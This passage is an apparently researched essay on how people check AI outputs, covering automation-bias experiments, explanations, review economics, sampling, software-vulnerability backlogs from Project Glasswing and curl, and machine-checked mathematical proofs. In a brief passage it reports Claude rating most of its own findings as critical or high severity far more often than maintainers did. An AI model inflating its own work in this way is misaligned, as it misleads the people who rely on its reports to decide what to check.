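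Experience gives some protection against accepting wrong AI output. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
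|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced readers were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, which may be far more than a hospital would tolerate in a real product. More frequent errors could make readers warier, so they might do even worse when a system that rarely fails gives them a wrong suggestion.

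Doctors don't always copy what an AI system gives them, though. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports on a randomised trial in real clinics. A classifier did barely better than chance at telling the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. The doctors evidently didn't adopt the chatbot's text wholesale. But the researchers didn't plant errors, so the trial can't show how many the doctors would have caught.

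### Do explanations help?

In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that people were more likely to agree with an AI system when it explained its advice, whether or not the advice was right. Several newer experiments have found much the same. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of people who followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share who overruled wrong advice was 40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, and did not make decisions more accurate.

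The type of explanation may matter. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed people answers to hard questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, half of them wrong. The participants had finished secondary school and could follow the subject, but mostly couldn't solve the problems. They earned a bonus for each answer they judged correctly. The last column of the table is the first divided by the second, so a higher number means people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

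| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.11 |
| An argument that it was right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 1.28 |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 1.29 |
| The model's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 1.39 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 1.44 |

Arguments for and against gave the best ratio and the fewest false acceptances. Palod and colleagues conclude that the full reasoning makes people accept answers regardless of whether they are right, but their figures don't quite support that, since the full reasoning left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. Each group had 25 people who each judged four wrong answers, so each figure in that column rests on about 100 judgements, and a difference of seven points could easily be chance.

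People also misjudged which explanations helped them. They rated the one-sided argument as helpful 83% of the time and the full reasoning 56.5% of the time, although their judgements were slightly more accurate with the full reasoning.

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue that explanations often disappoint because an explanation improves a decision only if it helps the person verify the advice. If an AI system tells the payroll officer to pay $880 "in line with standard overtime practice", she has nothing to check. If it shows 36 hours of work and 8 hours of holiday pay, all at $20, she can compare the hours with the timesheet and do the multiplication.

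In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested whether people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it. People solved mazes with a simulated AI system that was sometimes wrong. In hard mazes, following a path that the system had highlighted as an explanation took much less effort than finding one, and such explanations reduced blind agreement. In easy mazes, which people could solve themselves with little trouble, the explanations made no clear difference.

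Sources and links fit this pattern too. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot made claims about a dataset, and a citation beside each claim opened the steps and results of the analysis behind it. With citations, people rated wrong claims as less accurate than they did with only code or no explanation. They also rated correct claims as more accurate than with no explanation. The code was evidence too, but the researchers think people found the steps easier to use.

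Explanations have helped people judge AI answers to some reasoning questions. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. When people saw only the AI system's answer, they agreed with 62.5% of its correct answers and corrected 27.5% of its wrong ones. With explanations from a language model, these figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%, though people still failed to correct more than half of the errors. The explanations may have helped because an LSAT question normally contains everything needed to answer it, so readers can compare the explanation with the text.

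### Making people think first

A system can also use cognitive forcing functions, which make people stop and think before they accept its advice. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tried three of them. One group had to make a decision before seeing the AI system's suggestion, another had to wait for the suggestion, and a third saw it only on request. People followed wrong suggestions less often than with ordinary explanations, but they tended to dislike the designs that worked best. A company that chooses its software by user satisfaction might therefore remove the most effective designs.

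Later results have been less encouraging. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) asked 214 people to review an AI system's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before the final review, some people had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to say what would change if a step were different, some did both, and the rest did neither.

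People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and people who answered the "what if" questions accepted the most. That difference was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from the people who did no exercise. In one of the study's statistical models, the assumptions exercise was associated with less accurate feedback than no exercise at all. Participants thought the "what if" questions were the more helpful exercise. Pausing to think may do little for someone who doesn't know what to look for, and a badly chosen question can direct attention to the wrong place.

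Warnings about particular outputs can help people see where to look. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this with 72 physicians trained in AI. As in the earlier trial, the physicians worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, and the advice for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's overall accuracy on a benchmark, and a score and a red, amber or green light for each case. Their reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than those of the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

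The lights showed how three other language models had rated the advice. The physicians may have thought harder about the cases with a warning, or they may just have followed a second automated system that was better than the first. The trial's results don't show which happened. The difference matters when all the models miss the same error, because a green light could then make a doctor less careful than having no light.

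### Checking before release

If most readers won't check, an institution can have one competent person do it for them. In *Verified, not generated*, Dang and Nguyen (2026) studied this in a first-year economics course at a British university. A lecturer used an AI tool to turn slides and readings into podcasts, lists of questions and answers, and study guides. A teaching assistant whom the students knew compared everything with the course documents and had faulty sections regenerated. The students received the material with the label "AI-generated and academically verified" and her name.

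Producing and checking the material took about 30 minutes a week, or two and a half hours in all. For 85 students, that is less than two minutes each, and the work would take no longer for 300. Having every student check the same podcast would take far more time and rely on people who were still learning the subject.

Only the second half of the course had the AI material, and the previous year's students had none. Dang and Nguyen compared how marks changed between the two years in each half. Relative to the first half, the share of students scoring below 60% fell by 24.7 percentage points in the second half. But much of that difference came from worse marks in the first half. Students may have shifted their revision towards the half with new material, although Dang and Nguyen found no clear sign of this.

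The study also can't show what the checking contributed, because no group received the same material unchecked. The assistant's corrections are better evidence that the checking had an effect, since the first drafts were not good enough to release.

Students trusted the label because they trusted the person behind it. One reported "half-listening, waiting for a mistake" before noticing the label, then relaxing and learning. Another said the label made him more critical, because he could ask deeper questions instead of wondering whether the facts were right.

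Relaxing is reasonable only while somebody actually checks the work. Dang and Nguyen warn that a label can remain after the check behind it has become cursory, for example when the amount of material grows faster than the time for checking it. The teaching assistant is also open to automation bias, as the experienced radiologists were. Dang and Nguyen recommend recording who checked what, and when. This would show that somebody opened the file, but to find out how carefully they read it, the university would have to plant a few errors and count how many the checker caught.

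## How should limited checking effort be spent?

Dang and Nguyen's teaching assistant had only one course's material to check, and could check all of it in half an hour a week. Most checkers have more outputs than they have time to check, so they must choose which ones to check and how thoroughly.

A check is worth doing if it costs less than the loss it prevents on average, which is:

chance of an error × chance that the check catches it × loss avoided

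Suppose an AI system drafts supplier contracts for a firm. One in 20 contains an error, and each uncaught error costs $2,000. A careful review catches 60% of errors, so it saves an average of 0.05 × 0.60 × $2,000, or $60, per contract. If a tired reviewer catches only 14%, which is about the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused, the review saves $14. If each review costs $40, the firm gains $20 from the careful review and loses $26 on the tired one.

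False rejections reduce these values. If the reviewer rejects 4% of the correct contracts, and each needless redraft costs $200, the average cost is 0.95 × 0.04 × $200, or $7.60 per contract. The careful review is then worth $52.40 and the tired one $6.40. If a better AI system makes an error in only one contract in 200, the careful review prevents an average of $6 in losses per contract but causes $7.96 of needless work, so the firm would lose money on the review even if the reviewer were unpaid.

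A second review is usually worth less than the first. The careful reviewer leaves errors in 2% of contracts, so adding an equally good reviewer saves at most $24 per contract (0.02 × 0.60 × $2,000), and less if the two tend to miss the same errors.

When time is the limit, the checker should start with the outputs where each minute prevents the most loss. Suppose the payroll officer has an hour for these four, with her own rough estimates:

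| Output | Chance of error | Loss | Check catches | Minutes | Loss prevented per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New supplier's bank details | 1% | $30,000 | 90% | 3 | $90.00 |
| Payroll run | 2% | $20,000 | 60% | 40 | $6.00 |
| Supplier contract | 5% | $2,000 | 60% | 15 | $4.00 |
| Staff newsletter | 20% | $50 | 80% | 10 | $0.80 |

The first three take 58 minutes. She leaves the newsletter unchecked, although it is the most likely to contain an error. Her estimates can be rough, because the bank details would still come first even if their true value were a tenth of her figure.

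### Checking a sample

Manufacturers who buy parts by the thousand often inspect a random sample and accept or reject the whole batch based on the result. This method, called acceptance sampling, suits AI systems that do the same small task many times. Suppose an AI system copies details from 10,000 invoices into a firm's accounts. The checker draws 60 entries at random and accepts the batch only if all 60 are right.

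| Wrong entries in the batch | Chance that the batch passes |
|---|---|
| 500 (5%) | 5% |
| 100 (1%) | 55% |
| 10 (0.1%) | 94% |

The arithmetic is the same as for the rule of three. The chances barely depend on batch size, so 60 entries would work about as well for 100,000 invoices. A checker who can tolerate 1% of entries being wrong, but not 5%, might find this plan too strict, because it rejects almost half of the batches with 1% wrong. If the checker instead draws 200 entries and allows up to four errors, about 95% of batches with 1% wrong will pass, as will under 3% of batches with 5% wrong.

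Sampling works here because the entries are alike. If the AI system misreads a common date format, the error will probably appear in the sample, so the checker learns something about the entries nobody read. Checking 60 programs, each written for a different purpose, would reveal much less about the next one. The checker also has to notice the errors in the sample. If 5% of the entries are wrong and the checker catches only 60% of the errors in a sample of 60, the batch would still pass 16% of the time.

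A batch with 100 wrong entries often passes the 60-entry test, which may be fine if each error costs a few dollars. But suppose a single entry would send $5 million to the wrong account. A sample of 60 has a 0.6% chance of including it, and the checker would have to read 9,500 entries for a 95% chance of seeing it. It makes more sense to check every payment above some amount and sample only the rest.

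The sample also has to be unpredictable. A contractor who knows which rooms the inspector will visit can work carefully only in those rooms. An AI system's output can mislead a checker without any such plan. For example, a checker who always reads the first 60 entries will miss errors that start later in a long run. Drawing the sample at random after the work is finished prevents both problems.

### Passing the confident answers

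Selective acceptance automatically passes outputs whose confidence score meets a threshold and sends the rest to a human reviewer. The cost rule gives the threshold. If reviewing a contract costs $30 and catches 60% of errors, and each error costs $2,000, then review saves money when the chance of an error is above 30/(0.60 × 2,000), or 2.5%, ignoring false rejections. Contracts with at least 97.5% confidence can therefore skip review.

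This works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 97.5% of the outputs with a score of 97.5% are right. If 700 of 1,000 contracts score above the threshold and the scores are calibrated, the firm should expect at most 17 or 18 of them to be wrong. If the system is overconfident and only 93% of the 700 are right, the firm accepts 49 wrong contracts.

Confidence scores help a checker choose what to review only if they are higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Calibration doesn't guarantee this. A system that is right 90% of the time and gives every answer a score of 90% is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't show which answers to check first.

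AI systems' ratings of their own work can be a poor guide to what to check. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of the software flaws it found as critical or high severity, while the software's maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. A maintainer who read only the reports Claude rated critical or high would skip fewer than one in ten.

Calibration can also get worse when the provider updates the model or the firm starts signing a new type of contract. The firm can detect this by reviewing a random sample of the contracts that passed automatically. Without that sample, nobody looks for errors above the threshold, so the scores will seem reliable even if they aren't. The remaining 300 contracts will probably take more than 30% of the original review time, because the hard cases go to a person.

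### When claims outnumber the people who can judge them

These methods help a checker handle a given set of outputs, but the set grows as outputs get cheaper to produce. Kallel and El Louadi describe this with a simple model of machine-checked mathematics, in which an expert has to audit the formal statement behind each claim. If generating one claim costs *g*, experts have *H* hours available each month, and each audit takes *a* hours, then producers can make at most budget/*g* claims a month and experts can audit at most *H*/*a*.

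OpenAI put the computing cost of its August 2026 results at under $2,000 per problem. In an invented field with a monthly budget of $200,000 and 400 expert hours, the numbers might be:

| | Claims a month | Audits a month | Share audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 per claim, 8 hours per audit | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| $200 per claim, 8 hours per audit | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| $200 per claim, 4 hours per audit | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

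Kallel and El Louadi argue that automatic proof checking does little to shorten audits. A referee who reads a proof line by line will often notice an odd definition. When a kernel checks the proof, nobody does that reading, so somebody has to examine the definitions separately. They also assume that the capacity for human auditing stays fixed for years, because few people know both a specialised field and Lean, and nobody pays them to audit other people's claims.

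The assumption about audit time looks like the weaker one. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis when Alpöge released his Lean proof in November 2026, so a program could confirm that the proof matched it and nobody had to audit a new statement. Kallel and El Louadi themselves recommend shared library definitions to make audits easier. Their evidence comes from two releases by one company, and the model gives upper limits, not forecasts. A large backlog may also do little harm if nobody relies on the claims in it.

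### Untested ideas in science

Laboratories have a similar limit, but on experiments rather than audits. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about a quarter said it had shrunk. Forty-four percent said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as experiments or data collection.

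Checking uses up part of the time saved. Codreanu told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 89% of scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of that time checking its outputs, and 46% spend more than a quarter. Hall notes that the scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. Many of the researchers who ran the survey work at Google, which sells AI.

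A growing backlog isn't necessarily bad. Suppose a laboratory can test ten ideas a year and AI increases its list from 30 to 60. If the best ten are better than before and the laboratory can identify them, it gains, even though 50 ideas now go untested instead of 20. Codreanu told Gamble in an interview (*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, 2026) that the study didn't look at the quality of the hypotheses, so we can't tell from the survey whether laboratories are gaining in this way.

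He suggests deciding which ideas to test by scoring their feasibility, novelty and expected value. The weight given to each criterion matters because an easy experiment may yield little information. About half of the scientists said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, and a score that favoured feasibility would push them further toward such projects.

### Software flaws waiting for repair

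The best-documented backlog is in software security. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which uses its models to find vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit) in widely used software. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count for open-source projects, whose code is public and whose maintainers are often volunteers:

| Stage, as of November 2, 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
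| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic describes human review as the bottleneck. It sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without review by the outside firms.

Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports a lower count of fixes from the security firm VulnCheck. In Anthropic's public ledger, VulnCheck found 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. By that count, maintainers have fixed about 4% of the reported flaws, compared with 12% by Anthropic's. According to KIberblick, the counts differ because Anthropic's 629 includes every reported flaw for which a fix has since come out, while the ledger marks only 217 of these as "fixed".

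The trend fits Kallel and El Louadi's model. Openwall (2026) quotes the same dashboard on May 22, when Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches. By November the patched share had doubled, from 6% to 12%, but reports had arrived faster than patches, so the number of reported flaws without a patch had tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Some of the lag is normal, since a patch takes time to write and test.

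Some of the criticism is mistaken. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 to 1,670 in two months, and takes this as a sign that other people find the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings, so the rise shows that Anthropic had been listing some bugs more than once. VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities and Anthropic sells the models that find them, so each has an interest in how the numbers look.

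VulnCheck's attack figures are more relevant to how much effort the reports deserve. It knows of attackers exploiting only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities it credits to Anthropic. Fixing most of them may have prevented little loss, although attackers might have exploited more if nobody had released fixes.

The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but they gave priority to those that seemed most serious and counted real bugs that maintainers would probably never fix. The maintainers of curl, a file-transfer program with billions of installations, had a different experience with findings that no person had reviewed. On November 5, they received 45 reports of vulnerabilities from Anthropic's scanning service. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives their verdicts:

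| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last report recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it described. Of the scanner's reports, 91% identified a real problem, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. The curl team had recently raised its bar for calling something a vulnerability, which lowered the second figure. Almost two weeks after the reports arrived, the team had not dealt with 11 of the bugs.

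### Who pays for the checking?

In September 2025, curl received three or four security reports a week. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes a team of seven who could spend hours to several days assessing each one. In October 2026, about ten reports arrived per day for several days (Stenberg, 2026, *Daniel's week*). At four hours per report, the old rate would take about 14 hours of work a week and the new rate 280, enough to occupy all seven people full time.

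Better AI systems have made this harder. Curl's founder, Stenberg, writes in *ignore the slop* (2026) that reports of invented flaws have practically disappeared since spring 2026. Maintainers could reject those quickly once they saw that the function didn't exist. A technically correct report takes longer because somebody has to understand it and decide whether it matters for security.

Someone who can generate a report for a few dollars may gain by sending it even if it has only a small chance of being useful, because the maintainers, not the sender, spend the hours checking it. Anthropic's scanning service leaves more of the checking to maintainers, though with their consent. Projects sign up to receive reports that no person has reviewed, and Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page recommends the service only for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

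The curl team has tried to get more people to help with checking and to limit how much work arrives at once. Since October 26, it has handled reports of low and medium severity in public, so that anyone can help assess them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, accepts that this gives attackers slightly more time to use these flaws, but over 90% of submissions in recent years fell below high severity. The team also lets each contributor have only two proposed code changes open at once, which gives contributors a reason to send their best work first.

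Producers can also do more of the checking themselves. Engineers at the security company Aisle spent about a year examining curl with AI tools, which led to 35 published vulnerabilities, more than any other group has found in the program. In *A curl audit by Aisle*, Stenberg (2026) praises the accuracy of the findings and the skill of the engineers, who also contributed several dozen code changes. KIberblick, which runs a small scanning project, checks each finding before reporting it and says maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 reports. That is far above Anthropic's 12%, but KIberblick's 15 projects may have been easier to work with, and they are much easier to follow up than Anthropic's 680.

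### Asking for evidence that is easy to check

A recipient can also demand evidence that shortens the check. For a software flaw, the most useful evidence is a reproducer, a short program or set of steps that triggers the problem. Stenberg says that writing a good one used to be a difficult part of a reporter's job, and that AI systems now often supply them. A maintainer can run a reproducer in minutes, but it shows only that the program malfunctions. Many of the 45 reports to curl came with reproducers, but most were still ordinary bugs, not security flaws. Someone who knows how people use the program has to judge whether an attacker could benefit from the bug.

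More evidence can slow checking if it is badly presented. Stenberg complains that AI-written reports are repetitive and run to hundreds of lines, and he prefers a short opening paragraph written by someone who understands the problem. Proposed fixes also help, but the curl team still had to write its own most of the time.

For scientific code, *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* proposes that tools supply a small, easily inspected dataset that a scientist can run through the code to look at the result. The tool could also list what it has checked, such as whether it compared the output with known values. The scientist could then spend their time checking whatever the list leaves out.

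In mathematics, Kallel and El Louadi want producers to disclose how many problems they attempted and abandoned, who reviewed the formal statements, and which definitions don't come from a shared library. The number of attempts would help institutions estimate how many claims to expect. The list of local definitions would direct an auditor to the parts that need reading, and software can extract it automatically. They also propose four levels of assurance:

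1. A kernel has checked the proof.
2. The producer has also separated the statements from the proofs, so that others can audit them.
3. A named expert has audited the statement.
4. Someone has also published an argument that the formal statement matches the original question.

OpenAI's August results were at the second level. A journal could require the third level before accepting a paper, which would make producers find an auditor instead of leaving the job to readers. This wouldn't create more auditors, so Kallel and El Louadi also want journals to credit auditing and institutions to pay for it where possible.

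*ProofForum* (Trombetti, 2026) describes a website meant to attract more checkers by recording verification as a mathematical contribution in its own right. People can post AI-generated proofs there, and others can find gaps, repair them or certify that an argument seems correct. Trombetti, a mathematician, has posted several AI-generated papers without checking every detail himself. If most users do the same, the site will accumulate unchecked proofs faster than it attracts people to check them.

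## When is it reasonable to accept a result one cannot check?

Even a checker who uses their time well must rely on some results they cannot check. Patients routinely take tablets without reading the clinical trials, and engineers routinely use theorems without working through the proofs.

The philosopher John Hardwig defended relying on experts whose reasoning one cannot check in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). Suppose a patient has good reasons to believe that her doctor has good reasons to believe a drug works. Hardwig argued that she has good reasons to believe it herself, even if she couldn't follow the doctor's reasons. She might do worse by insisting on her own judgement, because she would probably misread the trials. Experts depend on each other in the same way. One of Hardwig's examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have vouched for the whole experiment alone.

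In Hardwig's examples, one person holds the evidence, or a group holds it collectively. When an AI system produces a result that nobody has followed, there may be nobody who holds the evidence. Someone can still have good grounds for accepting the result, but they have to be grounds for thinking the system is reliable. People trust a thermometer for this kind of reason, because somebody has compared its readings with known temperatures. An AI system is harder to test this way when nobody else can supply the answers.

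### Judging an expert from outside

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He listed five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement by other experts, appraisals of their competence (including credentials), their interests, and their track records. All five also exist when an AI produced the work, but some are much weaker evidence than they are for people.

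A novice can't judge a technical argument directly, but Goldman thought she could learn something from how well two disagreeing experts answer each other's objections. This evidence is weak when it comes from a language model, which answers almost any objection quickly and smoothly, whether or not it is right. The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood, one of nine contributors to Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, expects that it will often be easier for AI to convince people it has a proof than to find a correct one. Language models did most of the mathematics in Akiyama (2026), *Nonexistence of a Strongly Regular Graph with Parameters (266,45,0,9)*, but Akiyama bases the claim of correctness on proof checking and gives no weight to a model's account of its reasoning.

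A second model's agreement adds little support to a result if its errors are so correlated with the first model's that it would accept most of the first model's false claims too. Goldman made a similar point about a guru's followers, who add nothing to the guru's word if they would repeat it whether or not it was true.

Agreement on a long, unusual argument is more informative than agreement on a yes-or-no answer, because two producers are unlikely to guess the same argument. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro that reached the central idea of a famous construction by an OpenAI model without internet access. But the system's designers already knew the outcome, and even a hint to look for a counterexample would have helped it. Two systems trained on the same literature can also both repeat a mistake in it.

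A credential such as a medical licence is evidence of competence because other doctors examined the candidate, and because people who do well on the tested skills tend to be good at related ones. Benchmark scores are the nearest equivalent for a model, but a model's abilities can be much more uneven, so a high score is weaker evidence of ability on untested tasks. The provider can also suddenly replace the model under the same name, in which case the old scores may no longer apply.

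**Interests.** The companies that announce AI results sell the models that produced them. When OpenAI announced several major results in October 2026, it assigned a team of outside "shepherds" to each of three groups of results, according to DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026). The teams were to understand, verify and explain the proofs, check the credit given to earlier work, and decide how to release the material. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) object to hand-picked referees who know where a paper came from and what verdict its sponsor expects. Their objection is fair, but a reader can also check whether the referees published anything unwelcome to the sponsor.

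### When does a good record carry over?

Goldman thought a novice's best evidence about an expert might be the expert's track record. A novice who can't calculate when an eclipse will occur can still check whether it happens on the predicted day. After enough correct predictions, she has reason to believe the astronomer about an eclipse she won't live to see.

Correct predictions of near eclipses are evidence for the prediction of a distant one because both are the same kind of problem. AI systems often have their best records on tasks with automatic checks, such as coding problems with tests. Developers can also use those checks as a training reward, so a model may be much better at these tasks than at others that look just as hard. A record of correct payroll programs is therefore good evidence about the next payroll program, but poor evidence about whether the overtime policy is legal.

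The record also has to include failures. Wood notes that a celebrated success doesn't show how often AI systems have wrongly claimed a proof. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that the 722 manuscripts OpenAI released in October 2026 came from about 4,000 attempted problems, and that about half of the manuscripts were unverified at release.

The number of attempts matters even to someone who reads only the released results. In an invented example, two producers each solve 400 problems correctly. Both release only answers that pass a filter, which keeps 95% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones.

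| | 800 attempts | 4,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers released | 380 | 380 |
| Wrong answers released | 8 | 72 |
| Share of released answers that are right | 98% | 84% |

Some errors also go unnoticed. According to the Xena Project, around 45% of OpenAI's October papers have Lean code, which leaves about 400 without any. OpenAI withdrew three of those over a sign error. That is less than 1%, but it includes only errors that somebody found, and the collection is too large for mathematicians to have read closely.

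Paying experts to thoroughly check 60 randomly chosen papers without Lean code would give a better estimate. If the experts found no errors in any of the 60, a reader could be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of all the papers without Lean code were wrong. Many results that people call uncheckable are just too expensive to check one by one.

### Does somebody have to read the proof?

Mathematicians can now be nearly certain that a theorem is true even when no person has followed its proof. They disagree about whether to be satisfied with that.

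Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made the classic case against formal proofs about computer programs in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process. Colleagues read the proof, look for mistakes, simplify it, teach it, and use the result in other work, where an error is likely to cause trouble. Proofs about programs, they said, were so long and dull that nobody would put them through this process.

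DeMillo and Lipton renewed the argument in November 2026 against OpenAI's October papers. They object that a formal statement may misrepresent the original question and that the checking software may contain bugs. Both have happened, but experts had vetted the Riemann proof's formal statement in advance, and several separate checkers accepted the proof. They also predict that formal provers will always report failure on truly interesting theorems, but Fermat's Last Theorem had passed in September, and the Riemann hypothesis passed on November 20.

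Their argument about usefulness would hold even if Lean were perfect. They write that an unreadable proof conveys a single bit of information, verified or not verified, and that a student can't learn a technique from it to use on another problem. They challenge AI companies to choose one theorem and present it at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, which accepts all reasonable abstracts. A representative would have to explain the result and answer questions from the audience. This would shift more of the work to the producer, but it would test whether somebody understands the proof, and a proof of 17 million lines might fail that test even if it were correct.

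In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes claims verified in Lean, but that this is "basically an appeal to authority". He draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a skeptic. Lean automates the skeptic, but Friedman doesn't think he knows a result until he has tried to doubt it and failed. One of his examples is that a straight line meets a circle in at most two points. Anyone who tries to picture a third point soon becomes convinced there can't be one.

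De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, hold that a proof must be something people can understand and share. They consider proofs special because a proof gives reasons to believe a theorem that don't depend on anyone's word. A mathematician can in principle check the argument on their own.

Mathematicians often rely on proofs that they could never check alone. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to more than 10,000 pages by about 100 authors, and many people use the theorem without having read the proof. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis cited an estimate that mathematicians publish 200,000 theorems a year, most of which other mathematicians ignore. Hardwig would accept Friedman's description of Lean as an authority and ask whether Lean is a good one. Anyone with a suitable computer can rerun the checks on the Riemann proof instead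 of trusting other people's reports, but they still have to trust the software.

After Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture in 1998, a journal assigned 12 referees to it. They worked for several years and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not certify all of the computer calculations. Hales then led the project that produced a formal proof. He writes that he values mathematics for its consistency and its unmatched reliability in support of science and civilization.

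The Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the Riemann proof within about a day. This confidence was partly social, because experts had examined the statement and dozens of people had compiled the code. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), a history of proof and peer review, concludes that the 1979 paper was right that acceptance is social but wrong about where that social process would lead. Mathematicians now spend less effort checking whether each step is valid and more checking whether the formal statement means what it should.

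### Knowing that, knowing why, and building on it

Much of this disagreement is about what people want from a proof. They may want to know that a result is true, to understand why, or to build on it. A machine-checked proof can show that a result is true without helping people understand why or build on it.

Sometimes it is enough to know that a result is true without understanding why. In 1976 the computer scientist Gary Miller described a fast test for prime numbers whose guarantee depended on a generalized form of the Riemann hypothesis. A programmer who uses the test needs the hypothesis to be true but doesn't need to understand a proof of it. Nesterov (2026) points out in *Can AI truly prove anything?* that people already accept software on similar terms. A neural network can beat a grandmaster at chess although nobody can explain which chess insights it uses.

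Understanding the proof of the Riemann hypothesis will take longer. Torres reports that computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling its ideas to take years, and that journalist Konstantin Kakaes expects mathematicians to accept it before anyone understands it.

DeMillo and Lipton use Euler's formula to show what people might lose by stopping once they accept a result. According to the formula, the number of corners of a flat-faced solid minus the number of edges plus the number of faces equals 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a hollow inside gives 4. Mathematicians argued over such cases for about a century before they worked out which solids the formula covers. A kernel could have confirmed a suitably narrow version at the start, but that would not have prompted anyone to study the exceptions.

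Building on a result often means reusing its ideas. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) describes a theorem of his that was easy to prove once he had the right definitions. He considers those definitions, which later appeared in a 700-page book, the real innovation.

AI-written papers can also contain reusable ideas. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) catalogues techniques from OpenAI's October papers and classifies some as new and others as combinations of known methods. One technique, used on the conjectured limit to how many extra electrons an atom can hold (the ionization conjecture), studies the electrons through blurred observations of their positions. This adds an amount of energy that doesn't grow with the number of particles. The catalogue is evidence against DeMillo and Lipton's view that such papers have almost no use, though the real test is whether other mathematicians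 solve new problems with the techniques.

### The unit-distance counterexample

In May 2026, people gained all three from one AI result within days. Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives *n* − 1 pairs, and a well-chosen square grid gives somewhat more. Erdős conjectured that for any positive ε, however small, the number stays below *n*^(1+ε) once *n* is large enough. An internal OpenAI model disproved this by constructing point sets with more than *n*^(1+ε) such pairs for one fixed positive ε.

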